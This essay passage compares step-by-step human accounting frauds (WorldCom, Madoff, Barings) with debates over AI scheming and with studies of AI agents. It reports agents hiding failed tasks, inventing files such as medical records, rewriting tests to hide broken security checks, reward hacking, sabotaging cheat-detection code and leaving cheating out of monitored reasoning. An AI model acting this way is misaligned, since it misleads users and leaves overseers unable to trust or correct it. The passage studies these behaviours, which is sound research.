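Nearly all of them described a gradual process. An executive whom the researchers call Fred had used reserves and stretched the rules on recording costs as assets, and he could think of both as part of the game. When the reserves ran out, he wanted to report a bad quarter, but his chief executive refused and others proposed invented entries. Fred said he knew these were illegal but didn't object. He blamed his dislike of confrontation and compared himself to a teenager who smokes to fit in. WorldCom's accountants changed methods in a similar order, and Vinson and Normand also carried on after becoming alarmed.

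Fred's story suggests that rationalization doesn't explain every step. It helped him take the early ones, but by his own account he had no acceptable reason for the last, and wanting his colleagues' approval was enough to make him take it.

Another executive, called Cam, described how his first small falsehood was used to shame him into continuing. His company had missed its first forecast after going public by a cent or two a share, and the chief executive demanded a solution. Cam spent a weekend going through the books and found enough room in the rules to close the gap. When he later tried to stop, the chief executive asked whether Cam was going to tell his wife and children that he had been lying. Cam went on to lead the scheme and recruit others.

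The auditors helped too, mostly by approving the accounts. Six of the 13 executives took an auditor's signature to mean their figures were acceptable, and one said an audit partner had suggested estimating sales when the company couldn't work out the real number.

Some of these accounts also describe a friendly boss. Tom, a director of accounting, said that the chief financial officer had always been nice to his staff and had pleaded with them to help the company recover. This agrees with the experiment by Rose and colleagues, but Ikseon Suh and Kristina Linke worked on both studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

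Henry, a chief financial officer, gave a very different account. He said he had taken part from his first day, knew it was wrong and didn't care. He described his group as having chosen crime as a way of making a living. Yet he also said that "crime starts small" and progresses slowly, in his case from work off the books to false accounts before the company sold shares to the public. If he is right about himself, a fraud can grow step by step among people who intended to commit crimes all along, so gradual growth in the amounts does not prove that nobody meant to deceive.

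### Madoff's miracle

Madoff explained himself repeatedly, including in recorded prison calls with Richard Behar, extracts of which were broadcast on the radio program Fresh Air. Behar asked about a time, roughly ten years before the arrest, when Madoff had realized that only a miracle would save him. Madoff said there had been no such moment and that he had always thought a miracle might happen, because "you delude yourself". He compared himself to a soldier who goes to war knowing he will probably be killed and puts it out of his mind.

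Madoff's soldier comparison is more revealing than the word "delude", because a soldier who knows the odds has no false belief about them. Madoff was likewise describing a refusal to think about something he knew, and he never claimed to have believed that his clients owned the shares on their statements. He also can't have expected the miracle he hoped for, since no return he could plausibly have earned would have filled a hole of about $19 billion.

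Behar also shaped the answer. He mentioned a miracle first, and when Madoff said that people delude themselves, Behar added "slowly". Madoff might have used the same idea without help, because he said at his 2009 plea hearing that he had expected the fraud to end shortly. But the agreement between his two statements shows only that he told a fairly consistent story.

Madoff also argued to Behar that if he had wanted to steal the money, he could have taken it and left. He did stay, but he could also have confessed. Behar estimates that the family probably went through less than $500 million, a small part of what customers lost, but Madoff had other things to gain. Nearly $800 million went from the advisory side to the trading side in its last ten years, supporting the business where his sons worked. Running away would have meant losing his family and his reputation, which the fraud was protecting.

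FBI specialists who analyzed several of the calls told Behar that Madoff used phrases such as "and so on and so forth" to avoid supplying details he hadn't made up yet. Honest people use such phrases too, so they are weak evidence of lying. Stronger evidence is that Behar asked Madoff for specific incidents and conversations for ten years, and Madoff mostly couldn't give any.

### Before, during and after

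Suppose a finance director overstates profit and explains that he expected the next quarter to be better. The same words could be a rationalization, self-deception or an excuse. They are a rationalization if he had the thought before he changed the figure and it helped him to do it. They are self-deception if he went on believing them for two years while avoiding the sales reports that would have corrected him. They are an excuse if he first thought of them when his lawyer asked for an explanation.

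The best evidence that people rationalize misconduct beforehand comes from people who haven't been caught doing anything and so have nothing to excuse. Suh and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by the accounting firm EY in which almost half of the finance executives said they could justify unethical conduct to meet financial targets when under pressure. Saying so in a survey is much easier than acting on it, though. Sometimes a boss supplies the justification in advance, as Sullivan did with his talk of landing the planes.

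Self-deception is harder to identify, because people don't know when they are deceiving themselves, and others may falsely claim that they were. One sign is avoiding information. Jack, the chief accounting officer who blamed sophisticated investors, said that he put his head in the sand and stopped asking about his company's loans after the chief executive told him they weren't his business. Another sign is a costly decision that makes sense only if the belief is sincere. Raju's family pledged its own shares to put money into Satyam, which would be strange if he thought the company was finished. But he also feared exposure, so even this is not conclusive.

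People can deceive themselves more easily about some things than others. A manager can believe for a long time that his estimates are reasonable, because there is no single correct figure to compare them with, and for even longer that things will improve. But he can hardly believe that an invoice he has just invented is real. Several of Suh and colleagues' interviewees worked with estimates, which may be why so many couldn't say when they had crossed the line. Three of the 13 still denied wrongdoing after their convictions.

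Only Tom expressed responsibility or remorse for the victims. He remembered realizing that elderly people were putting their retirement savings into the company's shares, but he continued anyway, and he still described what he did as earnings management. Offenders' incentives change after the fraud, and it is impossible to tell from the interview how much of this he thought at the time.

### Why convicted people describe a slide

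Saying that the fraud grew gradually helps an offender in court and protects his opinion of himself, because it presents him as an ordinary person in bad circumstances. It also suits the offenders who later lecture on fraud for a living, since an audience of accountants will learn more from a man who resembles them than from a lifelong thief.

The executives who spoke to Suh and colleagues had fewer of these incentives, since their cases were over and the researchers kept them anonymous. They still had friends, families and a self-image to protect. They may also have picked up the idea of a slippery slope from books, lawyers or ethics courses. Suh and colleagues draw on the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who argued in 1940 that people explain their conduct with whatever motives their society treats as acceptable.

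The interviewers may also have encouraged such stories. Their first interviewee was so uncomfortable with the word "fraud" that they asked all the later ones about the first time they remembered "crossing the line". That wording suggests that the person started out honest. A man who had planned his fraud from the start could still have said so, as Henry more or less did, but he would probably have been less likely to agree to an interview. Seven in eight of the people the researchers contacted didn't take part.

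The stories may still be true, since Vinson and the others who drifted into fraud would also describe it that way. But an account of gradual drift given after conviction is weak evidence on its own, so it is more useful to ask which parts can be checked.

| What the offender says | What could check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It began with something small | The first false entries and their amounts | Leeson blamed a £20,000 error, but his account had lost about £3 million by the end of that month |
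| I didn't do it for the money | Pay records, share sales, court orders | Cam said greed never played a part, but a court ordered him to give up between $10 million and $15 million |
| My boss pushed me | Emails, voicemails, other witnesses | Sullivan's 2001 voicemail to Ebbers supports his account of the pressure over revenue |
| I meant it to be temporary | Attempts to repay or to correct the books | Enron's staff tried to find proper outside investors for Chewco before signing the deal without them |
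| I didn't know how bad it was | Reports the offender received | Ellison had shared a spreadsheet showing Alameda's debt with Bankman-Fried a month before he said he learned of it |

Dated ledger entries are the strongest of these checks. The order against Cam shows that he profited, but not that he did it for the profit, and he may be right that pride mattered more at the moment he gave in. Attempts to repay are even more ambiguous, as they were at FTX.

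Suh and colleagues let each man correct his transcript and comment on a draft. This made misquoting the men less likely but couldn't show whether they were telling the truth. Because the researchers promised confidentiality, nobody outside the study can check an interview against the company's accounts or the trial evidence. A court case with public exhibits is therefore more useful than an anonymous interview for testing an offender's account.

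Offenders talk most about what they expected when they told the first lie, but documents are least helpful on that question. People rarely write down a plan to correct false figures next quarter, and a confident forecast from the time may itself have been part of the deception. The best substitute is a message that the writer never expected outsiders to see, such as Ignatova's emails about OneCoin, which show a planned fraud. For most of the other cases, nobody has found a message from the start of the fraud that shows either a plan or an honest hope that the problem would soon go away.

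## Does sustained deception require a settled goal?

Researchers disagree about how likely an AI system is to deceive its developers for a long time, partly because they disagree about whether it would need a settled goal of its own. The frauds in the earlier sections are useful evidence because people kept them going for years, and people's goals are seldom settled.

Developers make a modern AI system by training a *neural network*, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. A procedure called *stochastic gradient descent* repeatedly changes these numbers slightly in whatever direction improves the network's score. The developers choose what earns a high score, but not how the network achieves it. An AI system is *scheming* if it pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue other aims later. A human equivalent is a guard who does his job perfectly for two years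 so that his employer will trust him with the keys to the vault.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming a system that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". These estimates don't cover quite the same thing. But if scheming could happen only under Carlsmith's assumptions, both estimates could be right only if those assumptions had about a 0.4% chance or less of being met.

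### The counting argument

Much of the case for expecting scheming rests on a *counting argument*. A system that honestly does what its developers reward needs a fairly specific goal, such as being helpful to users, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, from proving theorems to covering the Moon in solar panels, because each would give it the same reason to behave well until it has more power. On this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than honest systems. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, that because there are many ways to become a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously unless we know that training avoids them.

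Belrose and Pope answer with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. Suppose we train a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible questions. It could score perfectly in training by learning to add, or by memorizing those 992 answers and responding to the other questions in any way at all. The number of rules that fit the 992 answers is about 430 million digits long, and almost all of those rules get most other sums wrong. Judging by counting, we would expect the network to be useless on new sums, but in practice networks trained this way do apply what they learn to new sums.

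In their view, both arguments misuse the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat all outcomes as equally likely if we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Somebody who knows nothing about a race with ten horses could give one of them a 10% chance of winning, or a 50% chance because it will either win or lose.

Carlsmith replied that a count should still carry some weight when we know little else. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be strange to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Carlsmith accepted that evidence about Bob's tastes could quickly outweigh the count, and that good evidence about what training favours would likewise outweigh a count in the case of scheming.

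Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that Belrose and Pope should have counted the instructions that specify a goal, instead of the behaviours a system might show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training writes instructions at random, one binary digit at a time. An honest goal takes 20 digits to specify. A schemer's goal takes 25: 15 to specify "care about something in the long term" and 10 to specify what to care about. Any choice of the last 10 digits produces a schemer, so random digits produce some schemer about once in 33,000 tries, and the honest goal about once in a million.

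Hubinger's method also gives the right answer for addition, because a short rule for adding leaves more digits free than a list of 992 answers. A co-author of the essay replied that there is no reason to expect arguments about randomly written programs to apply to neural networks. Hubinger accepted that his assumptions could be wrong, including the crucial one that it takes fewer digits to start specifying a long-term goal than to fully specify an honest one.

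### Goal realism and goal reductionism

A defender of the counting argument could also say that the addition example isn't a fair comparison. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If an AI system's goal causes its behaviour, we could treat all goals as equally likely without treating all behaviours that way. Belrose has explained that she and Pope argued against goal realism to block this reasoning.

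*Goal realism* is the view that an agent's goals are real inner causes of its behaviour. *Goal reductionism* is the view that talk of goals only summarizes patterns of behaviour. Suppose a frog snaps at flies in a pond where every small black dot is a fly. A realist thinks there is a fact about whether the frog is aiming at flies or at black dots. A reductionist thinks the frog simply snaps, and people can describe its target either way.

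In the reductionist view that Belrose and Pope favour, an AI system learns many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and people may find it convenient to describe the result as a goal. The system would not store a goal separately from these habits, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the many possible goals training had put there.

They also think that an explicit inner goal might not control what a system does. They imagine hospital software that generates many plans for an operation, estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest chance. This software could be described as having the goal of avoiding lawsuits. If it searched through vastly more plans, though, it would be unlikely to arrive at blackmailing the managers into cancelling all surgery. It would more likely find a plan whose estimate is wrongly low, such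 as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

Belrose and Pope reject both the principle of indifference and goal realism, and see very little reason left to expect scheming. Carlsmith objected that they had left out two arguments about the path training takes. Training might give a system a long-term goal early on because that goal happens to produce good scores. Or, once a system understands its situation, turning it into a schemer might be the smallest change that raises its score. Another commenter on the essay thought its view of goals was probably mostly true of language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) but false of humans.

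### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith also doubts that an AI system's goals would be neat. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a section of his report, he calls an agent's pursuit of goals *clean* if we could replace its goal without changing the rest of its thinking. It is *messy* if it comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that is hard to separate from the agent's skills and beliefs. He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle, since a person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a description but can also take a cookie from a jar without having decided to.

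Carlsmith thinks messy agents can still seek power, citing humans as an example. But he sees some reason to think that scheming requires cleaner goals than ordinary helpfulness. An assistant could be helpful largely out of habit, while a schemer has to be helpful because it has calculated that this will bring it power, and it has to be ready to stop when the time comes.

Messiness could also make a schemer worse at its job. Carlsmith compares two factory farm workers, one who enjoys the work and one who loves animals and is there to earn money for animal charities. The animal lover would probably do the job less well, however hard he tried, because his compassion would get in the way. Troy Normand's scruples had a similar effect at WorldCom, where he refused to ask his staff for another false entry, although the fraud continued without his help.

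### An argument from human fraud

The fraud cases suggest that agents without a settled goal can keep up a long deception. If so, an AI system's lack of a settled goal is a poor reason to expect it to be honest.

1. People have no single crisp goal, meaning one precise objective that guides everything they do.
2. Some people have kept up coherent deceptions for years.
3. Some of those deceptions had no overall plan when they began.
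4. Therefore, the lack of a crisp goal or an overall plan does not rule out sustained deception.

Most of the offenders had wants that conflicted and changed, which fits Premise 1. Betty Vinson wrote a resignation letter but stayed because she needed the salary. Leeson says he once won back his losses and then returned to account 88888, which he would not have done if his only goal had been to escape. Calisto Tanzi of Parmalat is the hardest case, because his refusal to lose control of the company seems to explain much of what he did. But he also put its money into a football club, which did nothing obvious to protect his control.

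Premise 2 has the best support. Madoff was almost certainly sending out false statements by the end of 1978, and he continued for 30 years. The deceptions were less coherent than they looked, as Madoff's impossible trades and Satyam's clumsy bank letters show, but they only had to satisfy the people who checked them. In the larger frauds, some of the consistency also came from the records. WorldCom's accountants, for example, had to make each quarter's books follow from the last, whatever they personally wanted.

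Premise 3 is the hardest to establish because offenders' accounts of their own intentions are unreliable. But one sound case is enough for the argument, and WorldCom is a good one, because its senior accountants had rejected recording line costs as assets less than a year before they started doing it. By spring 2002, however, Scott Sullivan had a plan for getting rid of the false assets. The case therefore shows that a deception can start and grow without an overall plan, but not that it can continue indefinitely without one.

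### The wish not to be caught

For the most part, these offenders did have a settled goal, which was to avoid exposure. They wanted this for as long as the fraud lasted, and it often determined their next lie. Leeson, for example, forged papers to keep the auditors away from account 88888. Toshihide Iguchi did confess to Daiwa, but he expected the bank to keep his secret, so he may have had less to fear.

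Nearly everyone wants to avoid disgrace, but that wish leads to a long deception only in people who have something to hide. A schemer deceives to achieve a secret aim he had from the start, whereas Leeson had to hide account 88888 because of what he had already done with it. Sustained deception may therefore need a lasting wish, but one as ordinary as avoiding disgrace is enough.

### If goals only summarize behaviour

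A reductionist about goals can accept every fact about WorldCom and hold that "Sullivan wanted to meet the target" is just a short way of saying that he tended to have the books changed whenever results fell short. The fraud cases can't refute this view, but investors lost the same amount of money under either description.

Belrose and Pope say that many philosophers of mind, including Daniel Dennett, hold reductionist views. If reductionism is true of people as well as AI systems, then people have kept up deceptions for years without having goals in the realist's sense, and reductionism about AI systems is not reassuring by itself.

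If the commenter is right that reductionism is false of humans, the argument from fraud is weaker, because it would show only that agents with real but messy goals can sustain a deception. It would tell us little about systems that have no inner goals. Carlsmith thinks explicit goals help to explain what people do. He buys a flight to New York, for example, because he wants to be there and can see that the flight will get him there. Leeson's forgeries look much the same, since he wanted the auditors to believe a particular story and chose documents that would support it.

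The argument also doesn't revive the counting argument for scheming. Belrose and Pope mainly claimed that we lack a good reason to expect scheming, and examples of human fraud don't show what training is likely to produce.

### How often it happens

One example can prove that something is possible without showing that it is likely. A commenter on the essay applied similar reasoning to people under pressure to be chosen, such as job applicants and politicians, who often misrepresent their motives. The commenter thought this made scheming by AI systems worth considering but did not justify calling it very likely. Someone else replied that the comparison is useful only if the same causes operate in people and AI systems.

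The fraud cases are only partly comparable to deception by an AI system. Like a person committing fraud, an AI system that had given a false answer might face later questions whose true answers would contradict the first one. But it wouldn't necessarily share a person's fear of prison or concern about what their family thinks. Even among people, nobody knows how often a small false statement grows into a large fraud.

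The cases therefore can't settle whether 25% or 0.1% is closer to the truth, but they are evidence against choosing a figure as low as 0.1% because there is no crisp goal. Experiments on AI systems are a better guide to frequency. Carlsmith distinguishes experiments that instruct a system to pursue a goal from those that test what it does by default.

### Hiding a loss and seeking power

The strongest objection is that a fraudster hides something that has already happened, whereas a schemer hides what it means to do. Most of the offenders wanted life to go on as before. Ramalinga Raju tried to replace Satyam's false cash with real assets, and if he had succeeded, he would never have had to reveal anything. The founders of OneCoin came closest to scheming, because before they had sold anything they discussed taking the money and running, but their fraud was planned. The cases that best support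 premise 3 are therefore among the least like scheming.

Some of the unplanned frauds involved gaining resources and avoiding oversight. Leeson drew larger and larger sums from London, and Alameda's credit line at FTX grew to $65 billion. A person hiding a growing shortfall needs money to cover it and control over the records that would reveal it. This gives them a reason to seek some kinds of power, but that is very different from wanting to take over from the people in charge.

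The frauds fit better with another possibility Carlsmith describes, in which AI systems that aren't schemers behave like schemers. For example, a system that only wants a high score on its current task might pretend to share its developers' aims to get that score. Someone who hides one bad quarter to meet a target is doing something similar.

The remaining conclusion is narrower. An agent with messy and changing wants can keep up a deception it never planned, provided it has something to hide and a lasting reason to hide it. Belrose and Pope have other reasons for doubting that AI systems will scheme. One is that neural networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to switch abruptly from good behaviour to betrayal after noticing a subtle sign that it could succeed. This argument is stronger against scheming than against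 gradual deception, which needs no such switch. Madoff kept sending his clients false statements until he couldn't pay them, without ever choosing a moment to turn on them.

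## Can trained AI systems slide into deception in the same way?

The human frauds grew without a plan when someone had a false statement and a lasting reason to protect it. An AI system could reach a similar position either while working on a task or during training.

The evidence on working systems mostly concerns *agents*, which are language models that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out long tasks on their own. Suppose a user asks an agent to download a report and summarize it. The download fails, and the agent invents a summary. If the user then asks which page a figure came from, the agent must either invent a page number or admit that it never had the report. This is the cover-up route, and the agent is in much the same position as Leeson.

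Training can make deception more common without anyone covering anything up. If a false claim of success on a practice task scores well because the checker missed it, training makes similar claims slightly more likely on later tasks. Similarly, if a bank never audits its traders and each year dismisses those who report the lowest profits, after ten years most of the remaining traders may be inflating their figures, even if none of them changed his behaviour and nobody at the bank wanted this.

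### Agents that hid a failure

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 200 tasks that they couldn't properly complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The instructions were ordinary requests that never encouraged lying. Another AI model judged whether each agent's final report disclosed the problem.

| Problem | What the agent did | Average | Lowest and highest model |
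|---|---|---|---|
| It couldn't open the file | Answered without saying so | 63% | 28% to 98% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Answered without saying so | 76% | 55% to 90% |
| It couldn't open the file, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 54% | 3% to 90% |
| It had no download tool | Didn't report the failed download | 72% | 30% to 98% |
| It had no download tool | Made a fake file | 22% | 5% to 43% |
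| The file didn't exist online | Didn't report this | About 60% | 0% to 83% |
| The file didn't exist online | Made a fake file | 45% | 0% to 70% |

In the worst cases, an agent wrote a false document, such as a medical record, and saved it under the name the user had asked for. It then read the document back and analyzed it as if it were real. Each step followed from the previous invention, much as Iguchi's forged bank statements followed from his unrecorded bond sales. But no user questioned the agents afterward, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept up the false account.

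It's also hard to say whether the agents knew their reports were false. Some logs contain lines such as "Dose found: None", after which the agent confidently gave a dose. This is strong evidence that the agent had access to the information, though it may not have used it. Guo and colleagues define deception as a mismatch between the final report and what happened, which is closer to a misstatement than to fraud. They think this mismatch can arise without intent to deceive, because developers train models to give complete and helpful-looking answers, while a broken tool produces only a brief error message.

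Their follow-up tests support this explanation. Many of the original instructions required a fixed format, such as a choice from several options, which left little room to say that the file wouldn't open. When the researchers dropped this requirement, the share of cases in which one DeepSeek model hid the problem fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. They also told three models not to guess and to report anything unusual, and the models' rates of hiding the problem fell from 64–83% to 25–50%.

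*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on a longer job made up of 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup. A second AI model acted as the agent's supervisor, gave feedback and could send each task back. Events such as lost survey data put the agent under pressure. Afterwards, another model read the whole record and marked the replies it judged deceptive. Across 11 models, with 20 runs each, the share of replies marked ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3.

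Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception", in which an agent drifts a little from its instructions and, if nobody corrects it, eventually makes things up. In one case, a supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a particular reference number when it cited documents. Gemini kept leaving the number out, then claimed to have "internalized" the requirement while still citing incorrectly.

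These chains are the closest match to the human cases, but they come from selected examples. The published rates are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether deception grew from task to task or whether one false reply caused the next. Researchers could test this by restarting a run just before the first false reply, replacing that reply with an honest one, and comparing what followed. Nobody can do this with a human fraud such as Barings, but it should be feasible with AI agents, since *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that returns an agent to an earlier point in a task so that it can recover from a mistake.

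### Mistakes that nobody was hiding

An agent may also build on a false result because it hasn't noticed the error. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents that extend a piece of software in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, which is not how someone hiding a mistake would behave. The software still became less reliable, because the agents' own tests kept passing. After a failed stage, only about a quarter of the stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

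*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports less innocent behavior. In 72.6% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent carried on without correcting it, but its reasoning failed to flag the mistake in only 38.5%. If both figures describe the same runs, the agent flagged the mistake and carried on anyway in at least a third of them. This needn't involve deception, because the agent may have thought the mistake was harmless.

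Models also respond differently to the same failure. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave several agents an identical access-denied error. A DeepSeek agent investigated for several steps and then reported the problem, while a weaker agent claimed to have succeeded.

### What training rewards

Some AI safety researchers think that training will teach systems to hide misconduct whenever the reward depends only on observable behaviour. Developers can penalize a lie only if they catch it, so a system that lies only when it won't be caught will receive the same penalties as one that never lies, and will sometimes score better. Setting traps to catch lies may not solve the problem, because a system that falls for one could learn to recognize traps instead of learning to be honest.

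Whether training favours deception can depend on how often false claims are caught. Suppose a system often gets tasks it can't complete. Admitting failure scores 0, falsely claiming success scores 1 if the checker misses it, and −1 if the checker catches it. If the checker catches 30% of false claims, lying scores 0.4 on average (0.7 − 0.3), so training will favour it. If it catches 60%, lying scores −0.2 on average (0.4 − 0.6), so training will favour honesty.

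One objection to the argument is that the checker only has to catch enough lies that lying isn't worthwhile. A larger penalty lowers the share it has to catch. At −9 for a caught lie, it would need to catch only one in ten.

But this assumes the system can't predict which lies the checker will catch. Suppose 60% of its tasks involve code, where the checker catches every false claim, and the rest involve web research, where it catches none. The checker still catches 60% overall, but the system's best strategy is to be honest about code and lie about research, however large the penalty.

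Another objection is that training usually rewards only what happens within one short task, so it doesn't reward a deception that succeeds only months later. This is a good reason to doubt that today's training directly produces long-term plots, but a system that learns to hide failures on short tasks may carry the habit over to long ones. A further objection is that "be honest" is a simpler rule than "be honest unless nobody will notice", so systems should learn it first. But systems easily learn exceptions when those exceptions are rewarded. A chess program, for example, learns that losing its queen is bad and also learns when to sacrifice it.

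The argument seems strongest for specific habits in areas where checking is predictably weak. It is weaker as a prediction that a system will come to want power, because that conclusion would require steps beyond the arithmetic.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to get high scores without doing the tasks, which is called *reward hacking*. It also behaved worse in situations it hadn't been trained on. For example, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims, and in about 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misconduct mostly didn't appear.

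The result resembles the experiment in which people cheated more when temptations grew gradually. In both, a small offence seems to have led to larger ones even though there was no earlier lie to protect. But the AI researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so they showed that this can happen but not how often.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested agents that adapted without any change to the underlying model. Two agents bid for a client's contract, each with private information about what it could do. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When GPT-5 was told neither to lie nor to be honest, it made false claims in 64% of its turns before this revision and 78% after it, and its share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%. All six models moved in the same direction.

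But the agents weren't honest to begin with. Even before revising their instructions, they had told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions, so their deception didn't grow from a small first lie. Lying wasn't the only way to win either, since Gemini won every contract when the researchers steered it towards honesty. The main advantage of deceptive strategies was that they worked in more kinds of contest. For example, Qwen's deceptive strategy won in all nine new scenarios, while its honest one won in about two-thirds. GPT-4o both played the client and counted the lies, so the numbers also depend on its judgement.

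### The warning from ape research

In the 1970s several researchers believed they had taught apes to use sign language. Herbert Terrace, one of them, later found in his recordings that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that research on AI scheming is repeating some of the same mistakes. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in words such as "pretending" that imply a human mind.

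One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle and lied to him about being blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. They also point out that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look alarming. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between them. If the conflicting instructions are to finish a task and to shut down, researchers may describe the same wavering as resisting shutdown.

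In the experiment that looks most like a human cover-up, researchers told a model to manage a share portfolio, put it under pressure to improve its results and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and then hid this from its manager, writing in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using inside information. The researchers said the experiment showed that the behaviour was possible, but that they couldn't judge how likely it was.

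The criticism applies less to Guo and colleagues than to most, because they counted results over many ordinary tasks and tested which instructions mattered. It applies more to Ying and colleagues, who told each agent that its only goal was to win the client's business, so some of the lying may have been an attempt to follow that instruction. These experiments show false reports about work, not scheming, but false reports are enough to start a fraud that grows step by step.

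### Memory and fresh sessions

Madoff had to remember what he had told his clients, but an AI system often starts each session with no record of the last one, so it may have no earlier lie to defend. A new session that finds a false figure in the files has no embarrassment to avoid and could correct it. But it may instead take the figure as true and build on it, as the coding agents did with their earlier errors. The false figure could then spread through a company's files even if no session lied about it more than once.

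Many agents now also keep notes between sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents repair outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do. The agents often wrote themselves a general rule to update a test when it failed. In later sessions, when correct tests had caught a broken security check, some agents rewrote those tests so that the fault no longer showed.

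The researchers also used a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of these tasks with notes from the honest repairs and on 29% without notes. The notes barely changed the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Both models are newer than those Guo, Xu and Ying tested, so the problem didn't disappear with the models of 2025.

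No agent had lied before writing these notes. The notes continued a habit that was acceptable where it began but harmful elsewhere. Similarly, WorldCom's accountants first released reserves they thought were surplus, then released reserves the company needed.

### Fear of being found out

An AI system has no career or family to lose and can't go to prison. In the confession model, a trader starts to gamble once a larger loss would hardly add to his punishment. An agent that loses nothing when a user learns of its failure has no reason to gamble, but the threat of punishment won't deter it from lying either.

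Agents can still act as if they had something to lose if their instructions describe the stakes. Xu and colleagues tested two models under different levels of pressure, and both deceived more as the pressure rose from low to high. But at the most extreme level, GPT-4o deceived less and often stated that it had to be reliable.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated Staw's investment experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini model. After bad news, the model gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million when it had made the first choice itself, and $5.18 million when it had inherited that choice. Staw's students who had made the first choice themselves gave about $13 million. But the model gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget when the researchers told it to play an executive who had championed the division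 for two decades, owned stock options tied to it, was getting divorced and had college fees to pay.

The model may have been playing its part well instead of protecting itself. If so, whether a system acts to protect itself may depend largely on the role that users or developers give it. The evidence on escalation is also mixed, since *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when someone mentioned the money already spent.

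### Accomplices who are copies

At WorldCom, some employees made the false entries and others refused. Copies of one AI model working at a company would differ less in this way. A secret is harder to keep when more people are involved, but adding more copies wouldn't make it harder if they always behaved alike. Real copies would differ somewhat, because they see different information and their answers vary somewhat at random.

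Barkett and colleagues also had pairs of models discuss the investment. When the two were equals, they escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. This is a reason not to rely on one copy to restrain another, though it doesn't show that copies would help each other deceive. But investigators can question a thousand copies separately about the same events, and copies with no shared memory can't easily agree on a story.

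### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A similar record of Scott Sullivan's thoughts in April 2000 would make it much easier to tell whether he believed in the surplus reserves. But a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers gave models hints to exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. They also mention evidence that when developers monitored models' reasoning for cheating, the models learned to leave the cheating out of it.

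Something like rationalization may appear too. Ying and colleagues asked agents whether they had been deceptive and compared the answers with an audit. Most agents recognized all their own deception. After being steered towards deceptive strategies, however, Gemini recognized only 67% of its deception and Qwen 70%, and some agents described their false claims as strategic necessities. This looks like an executive calling fraud "part of the game", but the agents' new instructions may have presented the tactics as legitimate, and the agents may have repeated this description when asked.

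### Retraining

A developer that catches a system lying can change the system and every copy of it, whereas Barings could only have dismissed Leeson. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 specifically to deceive less, and Guo and colleagues think this is probably why it disclosed the problem every time a file didn't exist online. But it still answered without disclosing the problem in 62.5% of cases when it couldn't open a file on the computer, and in 75% when a file didn't contain the answer.

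Retraining may therefore remove a habit in the situations that developers test and leave it in others. It can also make matters worse if developers penalize only the lies they notice, because this favours lies they don't notice. Developers who see fewer lies after retraining need a separate way to find out whether the system has become more honest or harder to catch. For example, they can give it tasks where they know the true outcome but the checker used in training had no access to it.
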